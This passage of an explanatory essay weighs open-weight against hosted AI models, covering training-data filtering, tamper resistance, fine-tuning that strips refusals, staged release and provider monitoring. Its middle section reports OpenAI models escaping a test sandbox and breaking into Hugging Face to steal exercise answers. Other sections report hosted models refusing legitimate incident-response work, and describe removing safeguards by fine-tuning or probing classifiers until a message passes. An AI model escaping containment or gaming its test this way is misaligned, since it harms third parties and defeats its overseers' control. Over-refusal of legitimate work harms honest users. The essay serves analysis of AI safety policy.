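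In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a low barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $136 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a short attack can probably run a longer one. They expect the main constraint to be obtaining the training text, since the harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

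The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions about a relevant paper well when the researchers included its summary. A local user could give a model a search tool to find such information, although they could also read the paper without it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, prevented these answers, but no defence the researchers tried worked once they combined the supplied text with fine-tuning.

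OpenAI had less success with filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the company filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. OpenAI expected the model to know less biology than o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not similarly cut. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology.

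Halving a dataset still leaves a model many chances to learn the same fact, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got a better result by removing far more. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish how much they removed. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got a result somewhere in between in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third.

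Newer methods make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. To restore the knowledge in their largest models (1.8 billion parameters), an attacker needed about 13 times as much text as after "unlearning", in which a developer suppresses knowledge the model already has.

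*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only the length of about 15 novels. Both figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, partly because *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical writing in general, which is easier to relearn than the answers to specialist questions.

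Filtering training data can partly replace a host's classifiers on the topics it covers. It also reduces the need for later patches, because a new jailbreak can extract less harmful knowledge from the model. It doesn't help anyone detect misuse or ban a user, and it withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from an attacker, whereas a host can give vetted users more access.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method for confining dangerous knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch off. This might let a developer publish the model without those modules and offer the complete version to vetted users on its own servers. Roland and colleagues have tested the method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used it in its products.

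Filtering training data suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings in specific documents. It does little against fraud or propaganda, which require only ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues also found that it doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic or complying with harmful requests. Hacking is the hardest case because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

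### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning the model for harm, measuring how much harmful behaviour returns, and adjusting the original weights so that the next attack restores less of it. Circuit breaking is another. If such training worked, it would replace part of a host's enforcement, because a host protects its safeguards by keeping users away from the weights. Misuse would still go undetected, though, and a jailbreak that worked on the published model would keep working.

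So far, defences against hostile fine-tuning have done much better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues report that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of this gap in how researchers choose their attacks. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers searched much as a real attacker would, trying 40 settings and keeping the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10 percent.

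Each of the 21 models failed against at least one attack and ended above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The test concerned refusals, so it isn't evidence against filtering, which works differently.

Honest users can break these safeguards too. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia text, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the removed knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a protected model on its own documents could remove the protection without noticing. On present evidence, a developer deciding whether to release weights should assume that the refusals will disappear.

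### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

A developer that expects others to strip its model's safeguards can strip them itself before release and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

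OpenAI's researchers trained the model until it refused almost no requests. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and practice with a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 exercises from security competitions. They compared both with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the company's "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

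The biology version improved a great deal, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, and without hints it never completed an attack on a simulated network. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as using time poorly and giving up on promising approaches.

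OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss. The retrained version generally scored higher than these models, but OpenAI hadn't retrained them, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

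Other weaknesses could make the result too reassuring. OpenAI's training data was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also used simple tools and didn't try adding back the biology documents it had filtered out. It estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking exercises. That many failures would expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching downloaded software for flaws on their own machine.

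A worst-case test can partly substitute for rollback, because it gives the developer a chance to withhold a dangerous model from the public. It only works for dangers that somebody thought to test for, and OpenAI, for example, had no test for GPT-4o's flattery. Attackers' tools also improve after the test, and a developer that has released the weights cannot take them back.

The developer also judges its own tests. An outside organisation, SecureBio, helped test gpt-oss, but OpenAI made the decision. The essay in Transformer criticises the company for measuring itself against a changing standard, under its own rules and without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability and presented no comparable tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before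 release.

That changed in July, when the American company Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study, none of which found a material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The study seems to have been less demanding than OpenAI's, since the company describes training the models to comply with harmful requests but does not mention training them in dangerous skills.

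### Hosting the model first

Staged release lets a developer watch real use before it gives up control. Thinking Machines proposes to begin with defenders, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its weights. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the model. The company would release the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported it, not on a set timetable.

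Hosted fine-tuning is a particularly useful stage. Customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can see what people try to turn the model into and can revoke their access. Fine-tuning is closer than ordinary chat to what customers could do with downloaded weights, so it carries more risk.

The developer keeps all four levers during these stages, but only the knowledge it has gained and the repairs that defenders have made last after release. A short trial may teach it little about rare misuse. If serious cases begin at random about once every four weeks and the provider detects half of them, the chance of detecting none is about 78 percent in two weeks, the time Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, and about 4 percent in six months. Attackers who know that the weights are coming also have good reason to wait for them, which would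 make the trial record look even better.

A drawback of a longer trial is that rivals may publish equally capable models in the meantime. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages have to move quickly and says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical halfway stage, in which users run most of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The constant exchange of data slows the model down. Attackers can also easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers don't yet know how much a developer would have to hold back from a large model to prevent this.

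### Classifiers that users can leave out

A developer can offer a safety classifier for people to run beside an open-weight model. Mistral, a French AI company, released one in August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that checks text and images and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Many classifiers learn a fixed list of forbidden categories, but Shieldstral's operator writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. The classifier then computes

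score = eʸ ÷ (eʸ + eⁿ)

Here y and n are the values it assigns to the answers "yes" and "no". If y exceeds n by 2, the score is about 0.88. A mental-health service might block a message with that score, while a security research company might let it through.

An operator can also improve such a classifier without changing the main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another open classifier, points out this advantage of keeping classifiers separate. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its customers can therefore recover much of a host's ability to detect misuse, enforce rules and patch safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that classifiers help prevent accidental harm and deter unsophisticated users.

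These powers go to the operator, not the developer. Mistral offers Shieldstral only for people to run themselves, according to its guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so the company sees none of the messages. A hostile operator can leave the classifier out. Someone attacking the bank's service could also download the same classifier and test messages on it until one passed, without the bank seeing the failed attempts.

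## What provider control costs honest users

A provider's controls also apply to honest users, who sometimes lose access to help they need and have to let a company keep their conversations. Supporters of open-weight models therefore see the lack of provider control as partly a benefit. With a local model, nobody else has to see the data, and no company can ban the user or take the model away. A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 became their best-known example.

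### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype could hack. It had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access.

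The models then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the exercises. They used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, stole credentials, spread through several internal systems and took test solutions from a production database. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved more than 17,000 recorded actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected. Staff wanted a model to read the attack log and work out what the intruder had done. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The log and the stolen credentials it mentioned never left the company.

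This first account didn't name the hosted models. A fuller one, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face says this is because the safeguards can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. This fits Anthropic's description of Fable 5's classifiers, which block hacking-related requests that could serve either defence or attack.

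There is therefore good evidence that closed models refused. That evidence doesn't support the headline of Wei's *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (2026), an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, because Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log of an intrusion that its monitoring had already caught.

Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked its own staff. It advised other companies to have a capable local model ready before an attack, and four days later Boudier (2026) published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on the company's site. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded from the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hugging Face has a commercial interest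 in open-weight models, but it wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The incident is also a warning about uncontrolled models. OpenAI's models attacked with their usual safeguards reduced or missing, and anyone with the weights of an equally capable model could run it that way permanently. But a provider with access to all the records can still notice an attack too late, as OpenAI did. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company identified the break-out on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

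### Who gets vetted access, and how quickly

Providers' main answer to Hugging Face's complaint is to relax the safeguards for defenders they have vetted. Anthropic already had such a programme in July. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as free and open to professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards interrupt. The programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the break-in.

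Anthropic expanded its programme in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and building tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
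| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under Defense Access. Individual applicants need government photo identification, and organisations need details such as their business registration number. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw.

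Even two days is too long for a company that applies after discovering an intruder. Hugging Face, for example, needed its analysis within hours. Some decisions are faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards and approved about three hours later, but that is a single case. Defenders can avoid the wait by applying before they need access. Hugging Face's alternative also takes preparation, and an application costs much less than the hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.2.

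However, vetting excludes some honest people. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel access, and whether the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. A hospital's security team could fail on legal environment because of the country it works in. Security firms need separate approval to use their access on clients' systems. Approved users may still meet some refusals, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access at its discretion.

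The programme also requires Anthropic to keep users' data unless their organisation has an exemption. Vetted access could have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but would not necessarily have kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

### Mistaken refusals and bans

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected users to find this frustrating.

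When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that its safeguards diverted requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A low overall rate can hide a heavy burden on one profession. If security workers accounted for 2 percent of sessions and the classifiers diverted 80 percent of theirs, that would add only 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically diverted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. He would still have received answers from Opus 4.8, which would have hindered him less than an outright refusal, though Hugging Face's experience suggests that an older model doesn't always help.

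A user banned by mistake loses access to every model the provider offers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, or about 230 a day. Only about 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed, so 42,000 is a minimum for the number of mistaken bans. If the other bans were mistaken at the same rate, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to the minimum, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

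Appeals correct some of these mistakes, but a user whose work depends on the account may lose days while waiting. Users of local models don't face this risk.

### Losing a model that others depend on

After the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, about 100 security professionals published an open letter opposing the order. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories included the head of Sophos and Alex Stamos, who takes the danger seriously and had warned about ransomware gangs in April.

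The letter probably overstates the loss for Fable 5. The model's classifiers already blocked much of the advanced security work, and older, still-available models could find the flaws that had prompted the order. The letter is more persuasive about Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking classifiers. The government approved that model's return for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners.

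Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights four days after Fable 5 went offline. No later order could stop people from using the copies they had downloaded. This matters especially to governments outside the United States, because the June order targeted foreign nationals. If a foreign ministry builds a service on a hosted American model, the US government can interrupt it.

Providers can also change the conditions of use. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode earlier agreements to keep no data. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. A business can reduce its dependence by arranging a second provider in advance, but both providers may be subject to the same government. Local users avoid these problems but have to find and install any repairs themselves.

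### What providers keep and who reads it

Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the current rules for Fable and Mythos. By default, the company still keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems check the stored conversations for harmful content. Employees may also read some of them, and users with vetted access must accept human review of automated flags by default. Forrester notes that Anthropic logs all employee access and doesn't train its models on this data.

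People outside the company can sometimes obtain conversations too. Anthropic processes police and government requests, which can cover the content of conversations as well as account details.

These rules cause different problems for different professions. A hospital has to control who holds its patients' records. A lawyer may put a client's confidentiality at risk if a stranger reads a privileged document. For a journalist, the main danger may be a legal demand to the provider that exposes a source. If the journalist uses a local model, the authorities have to go to the journalist instead, who may have legal protections that an AI company lacks. Governments have similar reasons to keep sensitive documents away from a foreign company.

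Many organisations can't simply trust the provider with their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated customers found it difficult to use models that retain data. For example, strict rules govern who may see legal material or drug-safety reports. Customers also wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, though. The owners of open Ollama servers, for example, let strangers use their machines, often without meaning to. A small law firm with poor security may protect its files less well than a large provider would.

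Most of this confidential work also doesn't need a model with dangerous abilities. A hospital that summarises patient notes doesn't need a model that can build software attacks. It could get nearly all the privacy it wants from an open-weight model much less capable than those for which losing provider control is most serious. Security teams are the main exception, because they need the same abilities as attackers.

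### Finding misuse with less exposure

Monitoring catches abuse because it covers everyone's use. A provider doesn't know in advance which conversations will form parts of one attack, so it has to keep the innocent ones as well.

When a provider exempts some customers, it also gives abusers a way to avoid detection. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya research, scientists kept accessing Claude through partner services that retained no data. Anthropic now limits its temporary exemptions for Fable to eligible organisations and still runs its real-time classifiers on their traffic.

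Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the tool that searches conversations kept in the customer's own cloud storage for signs of misuse, such as a stolen key or an attempt to develop a hacking tool. The warnings go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch them. It is much weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, because a company that builds illegal surveillance tools, for example, would receive the warnings about itself.

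OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, handles this case somewhat better. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but not the conversation itself. OpenAI says its systems can look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. It is also developing an option where OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with a key the customer controls.

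However, OpenAI's investigators can't read the conversation to check the signal. Since most alarms about rare misuse are false, OpenAI would have to act on weak evidence or ask the customer for more, and a guilty customer could refuse or lie.

A provider could also have a model summarise every conversation, remove names and other identifying details, and group similar summaries. To protect individuals further, the provider could show employees only groups that include at least, say, 50 accounts. Employees could then discover a new kind of fraud without reading anyone's messages.

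A minimum group size hides small operations. A minimum of 50 would hide the single account behind the Wagner-linked radio station's output, though the thousands of fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba would probably still stand out. Removing identifying details also destroys evidence, such as the institutions and job titles that exposed the Iranian propagandists.

A provider could let investigators open the original conversations when a summary looks suspicious enough, with a second employee's approval and a record of each access. This would recover the missing evidence only if the provider had kept the conversations.
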